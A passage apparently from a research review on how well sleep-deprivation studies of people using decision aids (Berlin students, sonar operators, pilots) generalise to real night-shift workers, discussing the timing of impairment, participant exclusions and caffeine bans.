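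Caldwell and colleagues' pilots did worst at about nine in the morning after 25 hours awake, close to when impairment peaked in Basner and Dinges's data. Sauer's participants began their life-support session at the same hour after a similar time awake, so they may also have been near their worst. The Berlin night session ended at eight, shortly before that point.

### Who took part

Together, the Berlin and sonar experiments tested only 68 people with an aid after a night awake, and the experimenters' rules made both groups unlike ordinary night-shift workers.

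The Berlin team excluded extreme evening types, who would probably have been less sleepy at 4 a.m. and less alert at 10 a.m. than the other participants, so the exclusion increased the difference in sleepiness between the sessions. But evening types may be more willing to work at night, and the results are a less certain guide to their behavior.

Smith and colleagues warned the sonar operators that any caffeine, nicotine or alcohol during the 24 hours would make their data unusable, and encouraged regular users of caffeine or nicotine to cut down beforehand. The ban kept coffee from masking the effects of sleep loss, but regular coffee drinkers may have felt worse without it than they would on a normal night shift. Caldwell and colleagues went further and excluded anyone who drank more than three cups of coffee a day. Operators who drink coffee on shift might be less impaired than these volunteers,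 and might feel less need to guard against mistakes.

Volunteers in a sleep experiment know that they have missed a night's sleep and that the researchers are studying the effects, so some may try harder than usual for that one night. An operator on the fourth night shift of the week has less reason to, and may be so used to being tired that tiredness no longer prompts extra care.

The trained sonar operators resembled the people who use such aids at work much more than the Berlin students did. Their experience may have given them settled habits for judging sonar images, with or without a cue, that one sleepless night could not easily disturb. A student who learned to check diagnoses a week earlier has no such habits and could respond to tiredness quite differently.
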